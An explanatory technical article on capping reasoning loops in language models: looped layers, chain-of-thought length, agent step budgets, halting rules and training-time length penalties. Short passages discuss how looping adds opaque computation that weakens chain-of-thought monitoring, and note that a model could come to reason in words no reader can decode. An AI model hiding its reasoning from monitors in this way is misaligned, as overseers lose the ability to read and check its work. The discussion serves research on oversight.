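# Setting compute limits for reasoning loops in frontier AI models

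## What a reasoning loop is and what a limit on it restricts

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting it piece by piece. The most capable ones, called frontier models, tend to give better answers when they compute for longer before answering, and most of that extra computation is repetition. A reasoning loop is any such repetition, whether the model is running some of its layers again, writing another word of working, or taking another step in a long task. A developer, user or evaluator can set a cap, which is an upper limit on a loop. Test-time compute is the computation a trained model uses to respond to a request, as distinct from the computation used to train it.

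Limits on reasoning loops reduce cost and waiting time. They also matter for safety, because some loops produce text that a person can read, while others produce only numbers.

### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier models, each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which transforms the result. Every layer normally has its own weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A forward pass is one run of the network from the input to the next token. A modern frontier model probably has around 100 layers, according to an outsider's estimate on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

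A forward pass runs through a fixed number of layers. Information moves up the layers and across to later tokens, but not from a late layer back to an early one, so a calculation that needs more sequential steps than there are layers will not fit into one pass. A model can get past this limit by writing, because each token it emits enters the next forward pass at the bottom, and every layer can work on it again. The text that a model writes for itself in this way, before it answers or acts, is its chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) describes this text as working memory and argues that any sufficiently long chain of serial reasoning in a standard transformer has to pass through it at some point.

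Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, gives a small example. A user asks for two numbers whose sum is 10 and whose product is 21. The model writes down 5 and 5, finds that the product is 25, goes back, and tries 3 and 7.

In principle, a limit on the length of a model's chain of thought also limits which problems the model can solve. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision, if it answers immediately, can solve only problems in a class called AC⁰, roughly those that logic circuits of fixed depth can solve. With T steps of chain of thought, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a chain that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length adds little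 power, while one that grows in proportion to the input's length adds significant power on sequential problems.

Models learn to use this working memory well through reinforcement learning. The model makes many complete attempts at a task, called rollouts, a grader scores the outcomes, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In the simplest form of this training, the score depends only on the outcome, so training shapes the chain of thought only indirectly, through whatever helped produce a good answer. Korbak and colleagues think current models write understandable reasoning because they first learned from human text, but they add that nothing guarantees this. A model could in principle come to use words with meanings no reader can decode.

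### Layers repeated within one token

A looped transformer runs a block of its layers more than once before it emits a token. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model that its makers describe in *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), repeats its whole stack of 22 layers. It feeds the top layer's output back in at the bottom for a second pass, which makes 44 layer runs per token. Other designs repeat only the middle of the stack. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with two layers at the bottom, four that repeat and two at the top. With 32 loops, these eight layers give the model a depth of 132 layers.

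Each loop passes a vector to the next, and nobody can read that vector the way they read a sentence. Specialists try to decode such vectors, but their methods are still new. Looping therefore lengthens the sequence of computation between one readable token and the next. Researchers call the length of this sequence opaque serial depth. This explains the attention that followed when The Information, a news outlet, reported without official confirmation that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses looping.

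The cap limits the loop count, which is the number of times the block runs for one token. The training team sets this count first, and in some models whoever runs the model can change it within a range. Other models set the count separately for each token. The Universal Transformer of 2018, which introduced the idea of reusing layers in a transformer, adds up a learned stopping probability after each loop and halts once the sum passes a threshold or the loop count reaches a maximum. Geiping and colleagues tried stopping when two successive loops give almost the same prediction for the next token, which needs no extra training. In such models, easy tokens may never reach the cap. Whether stopping early saves compute depends on the software. Ouro, a looped model from ByteDance, has a learned exit gate, but Raschka found that the released code seems to compute all four passes before selecting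 one.

### Tokens written one after another

In ordinary text generation, the model repeats the whole forward pass once per token. The intermediate result is text, so anyone with access to it can read it. OpenAI, for example, hides the raw reasoning from its customers but charges them for the tokens. Its developer guide gives a range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per request, depending on the problem.

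A user of OpenAI's interface can cap the total number of tokens the model generates, including reasoning. If the model reaches the cap while still reasoning, the user gets an incomplete response, possibly with no visible text, and still pays for it. OpenAI therefore recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens when starting to experiment. A separate effort setting guides how much the model reasons without fixing a number of tokens. OpenAI's scale runs from "none" to "max", though not every model supports every level. The product team decides which levels exist and which is the default. Anthropic offers a similar setting for its Claude models, also with a default.

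Developers also influence reasoning length during training. Nanbeige's developers, for example, included a round of reinforcement learning with length control to balance accuracy against reasoning length. Evaluators add their own cap when they test a model, which can affect their measurements. *One Model to Loop Them All* (Ladhak, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of managing memory in a looped model and found that one produced shorter outputs. Much of the difference arose because fewer requests reached the test software's output cap.

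### Steps of an agent

An agent is a model that software connects to tools, such as a web browser or a command line. In Raschka's description of a model that operates a computer, the surrounding program, or harness, supplies the task and a screenshot. The model replies with a click or a keystroke, and the harness carries it out and returns a new screenshot. This cycle repeats until the task succeeds or fails. Each round leaves a record of actions and results that an operator can inspect, in addition to any reasoning the model wrote between them. The actions and results don't necessarily show why the model acted as it did.

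The person who deploys the agent, or the evaluator in a test, usually sets this cap in steps, minutes, money or tokens. *Task budgets*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, shows a budget of 64,000 tokens for one task. It distinguishes the budget, which caps the total work across the loop, from effort, which controls how thoroughly the model reasons about each step. Anthropic recommends a budget to users who want the model to finish its work and report progress as the limit approaches, instead of stopping in the middle of an action.

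The loops are nested. An agent's step contains many tokens, and each token requires one or more passes through the model's layers. Total computation is roughly the number of steps times the tokens per step times the passes per token, so capping one of these does not limit the total unless the other two are also capped.

### What a loop costs in tokens

Take an invented model with 100 layers: 20 at the bottom that run once, 60 in the middle that can repeat, and 20 at the top that run once. The number of layer runs per token follows a formula that Ladhak and colleagues give for models of this kind:

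layer runs = bottom layers + (loop count × repeated layers) + top layers

Two loops require 20 + 120 + 20 = 160 layer runs, or 1.6 times the compute of a single pass. Suppose the developer has enough compute for 10,000 tokens without looping, which is one million layer runs.

| Loop count | Layer runs per token | Relative cost per token | Tokens for one million layer runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.0 | 10,000 |
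| 2 | 160 | 1.6 | 6,250 |
| 3 | 220 | 2.2 | about 4,545 |

At a fixed compute budget, the model with three loops produces less than half as much text to read as the unlooped model and uses more than twice as much computation per token. A limit on tokens alone therefore allows a looped model to do more computation. For example, a limit of 10,000 tokens allows one million layer runs in the unlooped model and 2.2 million in the model with three loops.

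The example assumes that all layers use the same amount of compute and ignores the extra compute that attention needs over long contexts. Each new token is processed using all the earlier ones, so attention takes more compute per token as the text grows. Shorter texts therefore need less compute per token, and the looped model would in practice get somewhat more than 6,250 tokens. When a model repeats its whole stack, as Ouro does, there are no longer layers that save compute by running only once. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) puts the computation in Ouro's repeated layers at about four times that of a single pass when the model runs four loops.

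Koi-4B, which Ladhak and colleagues built at NVIDIA, comes fairly close to the formula. It has 52 layers and repeats the middle 24, so by layer count it should use 1.46 times as much compute at two loops as at one, and 2.38 times as much at four. The measured time per generated token rose by less, to 1.36 and 2.06 times the one-loop figure. The model also generated about 22% fewer tokens per attempt at two loops and 33% fewer at four, so the time for a whole attempt rose by only about 6% at two loops. Ladhak and colleagues interpret this as hidden depth replacing written reasoning. If they are right, adding loops can reduce the readable part of a model's work even when no budget requires the model to write less.

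### Why developers loop layers at all

Looping gives a model more depth from the same stored weights. A model that runs 22 layers twice needs about half the layer weights of one with 44 separate layers, though it does a similar amount of computing. The saving matters most where memory is limited. Ladhak and colleagues consider a device that can hold a model with 4 billion parameters (weights) but not one with 30 billion; loops let the smaller model use more computation to make up for its size.

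Memory use normally grows with each loop, because a transformer keeps a cache of intermediate values for all earlier tokens and each loop adds its own entries. *LoopCoder-v2* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) notes that in a standard design that loops the whole stack, both the cache and the waiting time grow in proportion to the loop count. Koi-4B can avoid the extra cache by letting each loop overwrite the previous loop's entries, which slightly lowers accuracy on most tests.

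*Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) warns that a looped model's depth counts only how many times layers run, and that running shared layers repeatedly is not equivalent to having the same number of distinct ones. Looping seems to help with reasoning. *RecurTrace* (2026) cites a result from Saunshi and colleagues in which a small looped block rivals a much deeper network on reasoning tasks. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which introduced Ouro, attributes the model's advantage to manipulating knowledge better, and finds no gain in how much it stores.

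### Limits fixed in training and settings that can change later

A user can change a token limit from one request to the next, but a looped model may work properly only at the loop counts used in its training. *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* (2026) treats the count as a training-time choice, and good evidence supports this. Ladhak and colleagues trained several small models, each at a single loop count, and every model performed worse at all other counts, both higher and lower. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) reports that models trained at a fixed count often degrade when they run for more loops.

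Developers who want an adjustable number of loops vary it during training. Geiping and colleagues drew the number at random, with an average of 32, and the operator can then choose a number for each use. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions where guessing scores 25%, their model gets about 35% with one loop and 70% with 32. Koi-4B's developers trained it with one to four loops, and in their own tests its estimated score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmarks, rises from 18 to 29 over that range. Testing such a model at one loop does not measure what it can do at four, and an operator can switch between them without retraining.

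How far an operator can go past the training range is less settled. *ARLoop* (2026) trained with at most four loops and found no improvement beyond four, even after its developers trained the added parameters the extra loops needed. But *UpLoop* (2026) found that a model trained with up to three loops improved slightly when it ran four, from an average of 58.07 to 58.55, close to the 58.70 of a model trained with four.

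## Choosing how many times a model repeats its layers

A team training a looped model has to decide how many loops to use in training and how much that number can vary afterwards, including whether the model can stop early on easy inputs.

### Fixed and random counts in training

With a fixed count, every training example goes through the repeated block the same number of times. Geiping and colleagues instead trained Huginn, their 3.5-billion-parameter model, with random counts that averaged 32 loops, drawing a new count for each small batch of examples. *RecurTrace* borrows their sampling rule, a log-normal Poisson distribution. The program draws a rate from a skewed distribution, then draws a whole number from a Poisson distribution with that rate as its average. Most draws are low, and a few are much higher. With a ceiling of eight, the *RecurTrace* version averaged about 3.9 loops, and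 about a fifth of training passes ran six or more.

High loop counts make training take more computation and memory. A training program adjusts the weights using backpropagation, which works backwards from the error through the computations that led to it. In a looped model, it has to go back through every loop and keep each loop's intermediate values in memory. Geiping and colleagues used truncated backpropagation, which goes back through only a fixed number of the last loops. The earlier loops still run forwards and affect the answer, but the program computes no corrections for them.

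Loops can also make training unstable. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, write one loop as

h(t+1) = A·h(t) + B·e + R(h(t), e)

Here h(t) is the vector after t loops, e is the input that the bottom layers supply afresh to each loop, A and B are learned matrices, and R is everything else the block computes. If A enlarges the vector even slightly, the growth compounds. At 10% per loop, the vector is about 21 times as long after 32 loops. In their experiments, training succeeded in the runs where the learned A shrank the vector and failed in the rest. They built a model, also called Parcae, whose design ensures that A shrinks the vector. They tested it at five learning rates, which set the size of each adjustment to the weights. Parcae trained successfully at all five, while a Huginn-style model with the extra normalisation that Geiping and colleagues had adopted for stability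 did so at two.

Prairie and colleagues also sampled a separate loop count for each text in a batch, instead of one for the whole batch. They measured loss, or how badly a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. In a model with 140 million parameters that averaged eight loops in training, the change made almost no difference to the loss at eight loops but cut it from 8.99 to 3.38 at one loop. The way loop counts are sampled in training can therefore determine how far an operator can later reduce them.

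Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, compared fixed and random loop counts. They trained small models from scratch on an invented network of facts and asked each model for the last item in a chain of facts, such as the spouse of a song's performer. They drew the random counts from a Poisson distribution limited to between two and eight loops. Each model moved on to longer chains once it had mastered the current length. The model with eight fixed loops learned chains of up to 16 facts, while the model with random counts got past 20. When both trained on the same chains of up to 12 facts, they did equally well on longer ones. The random counts helped because they let the model learn from harder examples.

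### What an extra loop is worth

Instead of adding a second loop, a developer could use the same compute for more distinct layers. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) measured the exchange rate between loops and distinct layers in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* They trained 116 models with one, two, four or eight loops. Every model ran 20 layers in total, counting repeats. The looped models had two layers at the bottom, two at the top and a repeated block in the middle, which ranged from eight layers run twice to two layers run eight times. Models of the same width therefore needed about the same compute per token, but those with more loops had fewer distinct weights.

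The team then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from a model's size and training data:

L = E + A·(N_once + r^φ·N_rec)^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

L is the loss, D is the number of training tokens and r is the loop count. N_once is the number of weights in layers that run once, and N_rec is the number in the repeated block. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data. The fit gave E = 1.57, α = 0.199 and β = 0.369. A and B are also fitted constants.

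The exponent φ measures what repetition is worth. If φ were 1, running a block r times would be as good as having r distinct blocks, and if φ were 0, repetition would add nothing. The estimate is 0.46, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.53. Running a block twice is therefore worth about 1.38 times its parameters, since 2^0.46 is about 1.38. The multiplier applies only to the repeated block, so the gain for the whole model is smaller. The same arithmetic gives the value of further loops:

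| Loop count | Compute, in passes through the block | Worth, in distinct blocks | Added by the last loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | – |
| 2 | 2 | 1.38 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.66 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.89 | 0.23 |
| 8 | 8 | 2.60 | 0.16 |

The invented 100-layer model from the previous section repeats 60 of its layers. If the exponent held for it, two loops would take 160 layer runs and give the capacity of about 123 distinct layers. Three loops would take 220 runs and give the capacity of about 139. In an example from Schwethelm and colleagues' own fit, a model with 410 million parameters and four loops performs like an unlooped model with 580 million, but takes as much compute to train as an unlooped one with 1 billion.

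These models are small, so the team also trained a one-loop and a four-loop model with about 20 times the compute of their largest earlier runs. The four-loop model's loss was 0.061 higher than the one-loop model's, within the range of 0.05 to 0.08 from the smaller runs. The penalty therefore did not shrink with scale, at least up to that amount of compute.

The exponent φ changes with the training method. Truncating backpropagation to half of the loops saved about 30% of the training compute per token, so the team could train on more text for the same budget. Loss went down, but φ fell from 0.45 to 0.38, meaning each loop became less useful. Hyperconnections, which carry two parallel streams of values from one loop to the next, raised φ to 0.65. Two loops are therefore worth 1.3 to 1.6 times the block's parameters, depending on the recipe. A team can't reuse the value of φ from someone else's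 model, but it can measure its own with about 20 small training runs.

The law predicts loss on educational web text, but developers mostly loop layers to improve reasoning. Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent differences between loop counts on maths and reasoning tests at these sizes. They cite earlier work by Saunshi and colleagues in which looped models did worse than unlooped models on loss and factual knowledge but matched or beat them on reasoning. A loop may therefore be worth more for reasoning than 1.38 suggests, though the fit gives no estimate of how much more.

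Prairie and colleagues asked a different question and got an answer more favourable to looping. They held the number of stored weights fixed, at 140 or 370 million, and divided a compute budget between loops and training text. Their law has a similar form:

L = E + X·N(μ)^(−x) + Y·D^(−y)

Here μ is the average loop count in training, and N(μ) is the number of parameters the model would have if every loop had its own layers. The best loop count grew roughly as compute to the power 0.40, and the best number of training tokens as compute to the power 0.78. With ten times the compute, it is therefore best to use about 2.5 times as many loops and six times as many training tokens. For the smaller model, the best average loop count rose from two at the lowest compute budget to ten at a budget 64 times as large. On Core, a set of general language tests, looping gave a slightly lower score than no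 looping at the lowest budget (7.6 against 7.9) and a higher score at the highest (16.2 against 15.0).

The two studies are compatible. At equal compute, distinct layers perform better than loops if the developer has enough memory to store them. If memory limits the number of weights, loops are a good use of compute that would otherwise go to training on more text. With eight loops, a Parcae model of 770 million parameters scored 25.1 on Core, close to the 25.5 of an unlooped model with 1.3 billion parameters. Looping saves memory, but the operator has to run the extra loops on every token for as long as people use the model.

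### Why larger models use few loops

Huginn's average of 32 loops is unusually high. Ouro runs four loops and Nanbeige4.2-3B runs two, while OpenAI has not published GPT-6 Astra's count. Compute partly explains the lower counts, since each loop takes as much compute as a new set of layers but adds less capacity. Ouro repeats its whole stack, so by the exponent above, its four loops would give it the capacity of a model with about 1.9 times its parameters, for four times the compute. This estimate is rough because the exponent was fitted to much smaller models that repeat only their middle layers. Schwethelm and colleagues acknowledge that Huginn and Ouro often match much larger unlooped models on tests, but point out that the compute needed to train them rose in proportion to the looping.

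Yang and colleagues compared loop counts directly at a larger size with LoopCoder-v2, a coding model with 7 billion parameters. They trained four versions, with one to four loops, on 18 trillion tokens of text and code, and ran each with the same number of loops it had used in training. Training all four took a million GPU hours, which helps explain why such comparisons are rare.

| Loop count | SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | Mind2Web (tasks on websites) | Average of ten tests |
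|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.0 | 27.4 | 35.3 | 38.0 |
| 2 | 64.4 | 35.4 | 34.5 | 46.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 28.6 | 35.1 | 36.9 |
| 4 | 22.4 | 24.5 | 41.4 | 34.3 |

On SWE-bench Verified, a second loop raised the model's score by 21 points, but a third dropped it to 15 points below its score without looping. On Mind2Web, however, the four-loop version did best.

Yang and colleagues attribute the fall to the way their model loops. In a standard looped model, each loop can start only after the previous one finishes. LoopCoder-v2 removes this delay by feeding each token, from the second loop onwards, the previous loop's result for the token immediately to its left, so the software can run different loops for different tokens at the same time. The drawback is that each token starts every extra loop from a vector that belongs to its neighbour, which doesn't happen in standard looping. According to the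 team's measurements, this mismatch stays about the same size from loop to loop while the benefit of looping shrinks, so the mismatch outweighs the benefit after the second loop.

The explanation is plausible, but the measurements support it less strongly than the team claims. They write that the benefit collapses after the second loop, but in the four-loop version, each loop's change to the model's predictions falls from 1.75 at the second loop to 1.32 at the third, then rises to 1.58 at the fourth. They also report that the mismatch is 30 to 45 times as large as the benefit, but one is a distance between vectors and the other is a difference between probability distributions, so their ratio has no clear meaning.

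Koi-4B, which runs its loops one after another, kept improving up to four loops, the most its developers trained it for. LoopCoder-v2's peak at two loops is therefore a result about its parallel design and does not establish the best number of loops for looped models in general.

Yang and colleagues also found that written reasoning still helps a model that loops twice. When they trained the two-loop version to write a chain of thought, its score on LiveCodeBench rose from 35.4 to 62.3. A developer therefore has good reason to combine looping with written reasoning in one model, and then needs a cap on each.

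### Running more loops than in training

An operator may hope to get better answers by raising the loop count beyond the training range. Prairie and colleagues tested this with models that had averaged between 2 and 12 loops in training, running them for up to 24. Loss followed a curve that flattens out:

L(T) = L_floor + Z·e^(−z·T/μ)

T is the number of loops in use, μ is the training average, Z and z are fitted constants, and L_floor is the loss that the training law predicts. Most of the gain occurs by the time T reaches μ. If this formula described all looped models, a cap far above the training average would only waste compute.

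In other experiments, too many loops reduced accuracy, an effect researchers call overthinking. *RecurTrace* reports results on MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems, for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with up to eight loops. The model scored 50.0% with one loop (no repetition), 54.7% with two and 53.6% with eight. With sixteen loops, twice its training maximum, it scored 47.5%, worse than with no repetition.

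Extra loops help most clearly when a problem needs more steps than the training problems did. In experiments by Kohli and colleagues, models trained on chains of up to 12 facts could follow longer chains if they ran more loops than in training. A model trained with six loops reached 14 facts this way, and one trained with eight reached 19. Models trained with four loops or fewer got no such benefit. In the main experiment, where chain lengths grew during training, running more than about 15 loops did not further improve the model trained with random loop counts. For chains of every length, the models' margin between the right answer and the closest alternative rose to a peak and then declined as loops increased. The decline was slower in the model trained with random counts, which is another reason to train with random counts if operators will be able to change the number of loops.

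Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, propose a cause for overthinking. In an ordinary looped model, each loop's output completely replaces the previous loop's. This allows what they call latent overthinking, in which a bad loop overwrites a correct intermediate result and later loops have only the damaged version to work from.

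Their evidence comes from hard Sudoku puzzles and a model called TRM, which has 7 million parameters. TRM solved 62.2% of the puzzles after 468 layer runs, but only 58.1% after 1,872. Among a set of puzzles that it had solved, it had lost 19.7% of the solutions 36 updates later. Li and colleagues built InfiLoop, a model of the same size that mixes each new output into the existing vector:

h(t) = h(t−1) + γ(t)·(z(t) − h(t−1))

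Here z(t) is the new output and γ(t) is a number between 0 and 1. If γ were 1, the new output would replace the old vector, as in ordinary looping, and if γ were 0, it would have no effect. The model computes γ by scoring the new output and comparing that score with the accumulated scores of earlier outputs, which fade with age. On average, γ was about 0.40 while the model was still searching, rose to 0.91 at the update that completed the puzzle, then settled at 0.56. InfiLoop kept every solution in the comparison for the 36 updates. A version trained without the scoring had an accuracy of 84.1% after 1,872 layer runs, compared with 90.9% for the version with it, which suggests that choosing what to keep matters.

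The "tens of thousands" in the title refers to layer runs. The longest test ran 24,960 of them, which is 12,480 passes through a block of two layers and about 50 times the depth used in training. InfiLoop solved 92.4% of puzzles after 3,744 layer runs and 92.74% after 24,960, a gain of a third of a percentage point for nearly seven times the compute. Two other models also still solved most puzzles at the full depth. FPRM, a looped model that stabilizes its updates differently, solved 91.63%. A TRM that Li and colleagues retrained from its published recipe solved 83.65%, well above the best score of the TRM in their overthinking test. Overwriting evidently does not ruin every ordinary looped model that runs for a long time.

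These results come from models 500 times smaller than Huginn, working on puzzles with a single correct solution. They show that a looped model can stay stable at extreme depth. It is not known whether a language model would benefit from that depth, and InfiLoop's own curve flattens at the end, which gives little reason to expect it.

### Rules that let the model stop itself

A single count for all inputs wastes loops on easy ones and may be too low for hard ones. Halting rules let the count vary. The Universal Transformer takes its summed stopping probability from Adaptive Computation Time, which Alex Graves proposed in 2016. Training with this rule rewards the model for accuracy and penalises extra steps. PonderNet, from 2021, trains the model so that its stopping times resemble a geometric distribution, in which the chance of stopping is the same at every step. Neither objective guarantees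 that the model will stop, because the stopping probabilities can stay close to zero and a geometric distribution gives even very large numbers of steps a small probability.

These two rules failed in the opposite direction when *RecurTrace* compared halting methods on the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Both stopped after a single loop every time and scored 50.0%. With a minimum of two loops, neither ever ran a third. The researchers had added loops to an already trained model, and the two rules might do better in a model trained with loops from the start. A third method, CALM, stops once the model is confident. It used 5.6 loops on average and scored 54.1%, which was lower than the score for a fixed count of two loops.

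*RecurTrace* introduces a rule trained on a more direct signal. During training, the program checks whether any later loop would lower the loss by more than a set margin, and a small added network learns to predict the result of that check. The rule scored 56.9% with an average of 2.04 loops. Much of the improvement over a single loop came from requiring at least two loops, because the network usually stopped after one without that minimum. Choosing the best count for every question with hindsight would have scored 61.0%. The method also sets a maximum, since the network can keep predicting that another loop will help when none will.

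Convergence rules instead stop when another loop no longer changes much. Kohli and colleagues found that Huginn's version, which compares successive predictions for the next token, often stopped their models too early, because a prediction can hold steady while the model's confidence is still low. They got better results by also requiring high confidence. FPRM applies the test to the vector itself and stops when it reaches a fixed point, meaning that another loop would return the same vector. These tests don't optimise an objective, and they depend on the computation settling, which sometimes never happens.

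Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, studied why settling takes so long. Near a solution, the vector often swings back and forth around its final position, and the slowest swing sets the pace for everything else. If each loop shrinks the swing by a factor r, the number of loops needed to bring it within a tolerance δ is roughly

log(1/δ) / (−log r)

For a tolerance of 0.01, this gives about 44 loops when r is 0.9 and about 458 when r is 0.99. When r is 1, the vector never settles, so the rule never stops the model. Park and Rusch confirmed the effect in FPRM by removing the slow swing once the vector was close to a solution. The vector settled sooner and the answer stayed the same. Removing the swing earlier made the answers worse, so the swing is part of the computation for some of the run.

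Their own model, QRR, also has 7 million parameters. Its design makes certain rotations of the vector irrelevant to the answer, and its halting rule ignores them. On the Sudoku puzzles, QRR halted after a median of 27 steps, compared with 122 for FPRM. When it halted, 99.9% of its answers were right, compared with 91.1% for FPRM. On mazes with a single solution, QRR took more steps than FPRM, with a median of 42 compared with 36.

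Even QRR needed a maximum, which Park and Rusch set at 35,000 steps for Sudoku. About 2% of runs reached it without halting. QRR's overall accuracy of 97.9% is almost exactly the share of runs that halted with a correct answer, so nearly all the runs that hit the cap must have failed. Raising the cap further would probably rescue few of them. A typical halting time is also a poor guide to setting the cap, because half of the runs stopped within 27 steps but the 95th percentile was 865. In another version of the model, with a simpler rotation rule, the halting test never stopped a run, even though 91.3% of the answers were correct.

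## Choosing how long a model may reason in text

Developers limit a model's written reasoning during training by capping the length of each attempt at a problem, which influences how much the finished model tends to write. After release, they and their customers cap how much it writes on each request.

### The maximum length of an attempt in training

Rollouts, the attempts a model makes in reinforcement learning, have a maximum length, partly because long ones take up memory. In *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the training program for the language model Mellum2 could fit two rollouts in each small batch when the maximum was 16,384 tokens, but only one when it was 40,960.

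The reasons developers publish for their limits are mostly practical. *PAEC* (2026), which tests a new training method, sets the limit at 3,072 tokens because of "computational constraints". *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) uses a limit of roughly 16,000 tokens so that fewer than 10% of rollouts would exceed it at the start of training. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026), on training search agents, lists a maximum of 4,096 tokens in a table of settings but gives no reason.

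Of these, the 10% rule is the closest to a method, because another team could apply it to its own model. But it bases the limit on how much the model already writes, and the problems may need more. If the longest rollouts are mostly attempts at the hardest problems, a limit that lets 90% of rollouts finish may still cut short many of the attempts that matter most.

A rollout that reaches the limit usually has no final answer, so the grader has nothing to reward even if the reasoning was sound. In the *PAEC* experiments, this happened to about a tenth of rollouts early in training. The limit therefore acts as a hidden penalty on length. Suppose a model has two ways of solving a problem. The short way works 40% of the time, and the long way works 60% of the time if the model can finish. If half of the long attempts hit the limit, their success rate in training is only 30%, and training favours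 the short way.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on two large open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a similar bias that could arise by accident. DeepSeek's computing cluster can interrupt any job for more urgent work. If the program restarted interrupted rollouts from the beginning, short ones would be more likely to finish, and the model would learn to write less. The program therefore saves each token as the model writes it and resumes from the last one.

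Developers can also raise a length limit in stages. DeepSeek did so in pre-training, the earlier phase in which a model learns to predict text. It started with sequences of 4,000 tokens and moved to 16,000, 64,000 and then one million, though it doesn't explain the choice of lengths where it describes the schedule. In reinforcement learning, a staged limit would reduce the compute used per rollout at first, and the team could raise the limit whenever too many rollouts reached it before finishing.

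### Penalties on long answers

A length penalty reduces the reward gradually as a rollout gets longer. One common version comes from DAPO, a training recipe published in 2025. *One Policy, Any Budget* writes it out as follows:

penalty = 0, if length ≤ L

penalty = (L − length) / W, if L < length ≤ L + W

penalty = −1, if length > L + W

The penalty begins at a length of L tokens and grows to its full size over the next W tokens. If L were 12,000 and W were 4,000, a rollout of 14,000 tokens would get a penalty of −0.5. The search-agent team multiplied the penalty by 0.05 before adding it to the other rewards, so no rollout lost more than 0.05 for its length.

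A fixed threshold treats easy and hard problems alike. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes Xiaomi's penalty, which instead compares rollouts for the same problem. The reference length is a chosen percentile of the lengths of the successful rollouts. A successful rollout that exceeds the reference by more than a set margin loses some of its reward, up to a maximum deduction. Suppose the reference is 10,000 tokens and the deduction rises linearly from zero at 10% over the reference to its maximum at 50% over. A successful rollout of 13,000 tokens is 30% over, so it loses half of the maximum. The penalty applies only to problems that the model solves in more than a set share of its attempts, which protects long reasoning on problems it rarely solves. Xiaomi reports that the penalty slows the growth in tokens during training and improves generalization.

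A badly designed penalty can teach a model to give short wrong answers. *HMPO* (2026) guards against this by multiplying the reward for accuracy by a reward for brevity:

reward = accuracy × min(1, cos(π·n / 2b) + λ)

Here n is the length of the answer, b is a budget that adapts during training, and λ is a constant. If b were 8,000 tokens and λ were 0.2, a correct answer of 4,000 tokens would get a reward of 0.91 and one of 7,000 would get 0.40. A correct answer that reaches or exceeds the budget gets zero, the same as a wrong one. If every correct answer to a hard problem is that long, the model learns nothing from getting it right.

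Whether a model needs a length penalty depends on the rest of its training. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) compares three rewards for a model that answers questions about sound. With GRPO, a standard method that scores each rollout against others for the same problem, the model's reasoning shrank almost to nothing. With the researchers' own reward but no length penalty, the reasoning grew uncontrollably without a matching gain in accuracy. Adding the penalty kept the length stable. Adding a penalty to plain GRPO would probably have shortened the reasoning even further.

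With most length penalties, a developer chooses the penalty's strength and learns the resulting length only after training. *LACONIC* (2026) instead lets the developer choose an average length, and automatically adjusts the penalty's strength to keep the model near it. In a small maths model with budgets between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, the average length soon fell below the budget and stayed close to it. This makes a chosen length easy to enforce, but the developer still has to decide what it should be.

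In the version of Mellum2 that answers directly, the developers reduced the reward for correct answers containing expressions such as "wait", "actually" and "hmm", which tend to mark a change of course. Late in training, maths answers contained an average of 0.6 of these expressions, compared with 7.3 in a run without the penalty. The rate per thousand characters fell proportionally less, from 0.75 to 0.21, so the answers probably also became much shorter. The developers did not apply the penalty to maths and reasoning tasks in the model's thinking mode, where such words are legitimate.

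### Effort settings and budgets in use

*DeepSeek-V4* explains how a developer can build an effort scale like those OpenAI and Anthropic offer. DeepSeek's models have three modes: Non-think, Think High and Think Max. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for the modes, with a different length penalty and context window (the most text a model can handle at once, including the question) for each mode. It then trained a single final model to imitate the specialists. In Think Max, the software also adds an instruction to write out every step, including rejected alternatives.

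An effort level built this way doesn't correspond to a fixed number of tokens. How much the model writes depends on the penalties and windows used in training, and DeepSeek's description of the method gives no figures for either. In its tests of knowledge and reasoning, DeepSeek used windows of 8,000, 128,000 and 384,000 tokens for the three modes. These are upper limits, and the model's usual output may be far shorter.

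A user who keeps the default setting relies on the developer's choice, and the right choice can depend on technical details that the user is unlikely to know. DeepSeek's models normally keep all their reasoning while they work with tools. The previous version discarded it whenever a new user message arrived, so the model used tokens reconstructing its progress. Some agent software passes tool results to the model as if they were user messages, which can also cause the reasoning to be discarded, so DeepSeek recommends the non-thinking mode for that software.

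For an agent, the cap has to cover the whole task. DeepSeek allowed up to 500 tool calls at the highest effort in its tests on formal mathematics, while Anthropic's task budgets are set in tokens. An agent also has to use its budget sensibly, which developers can train it to do. *One Policy, Any Budget* describes AnySearch, a search agent that first learns to write a budget entry at the start of every round and later works without these entries. A single AnySearch model covers the whole range of budgets tested, whereas the usual alternative is to train a separate model for each budget.

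### Where more reasoning stops helping

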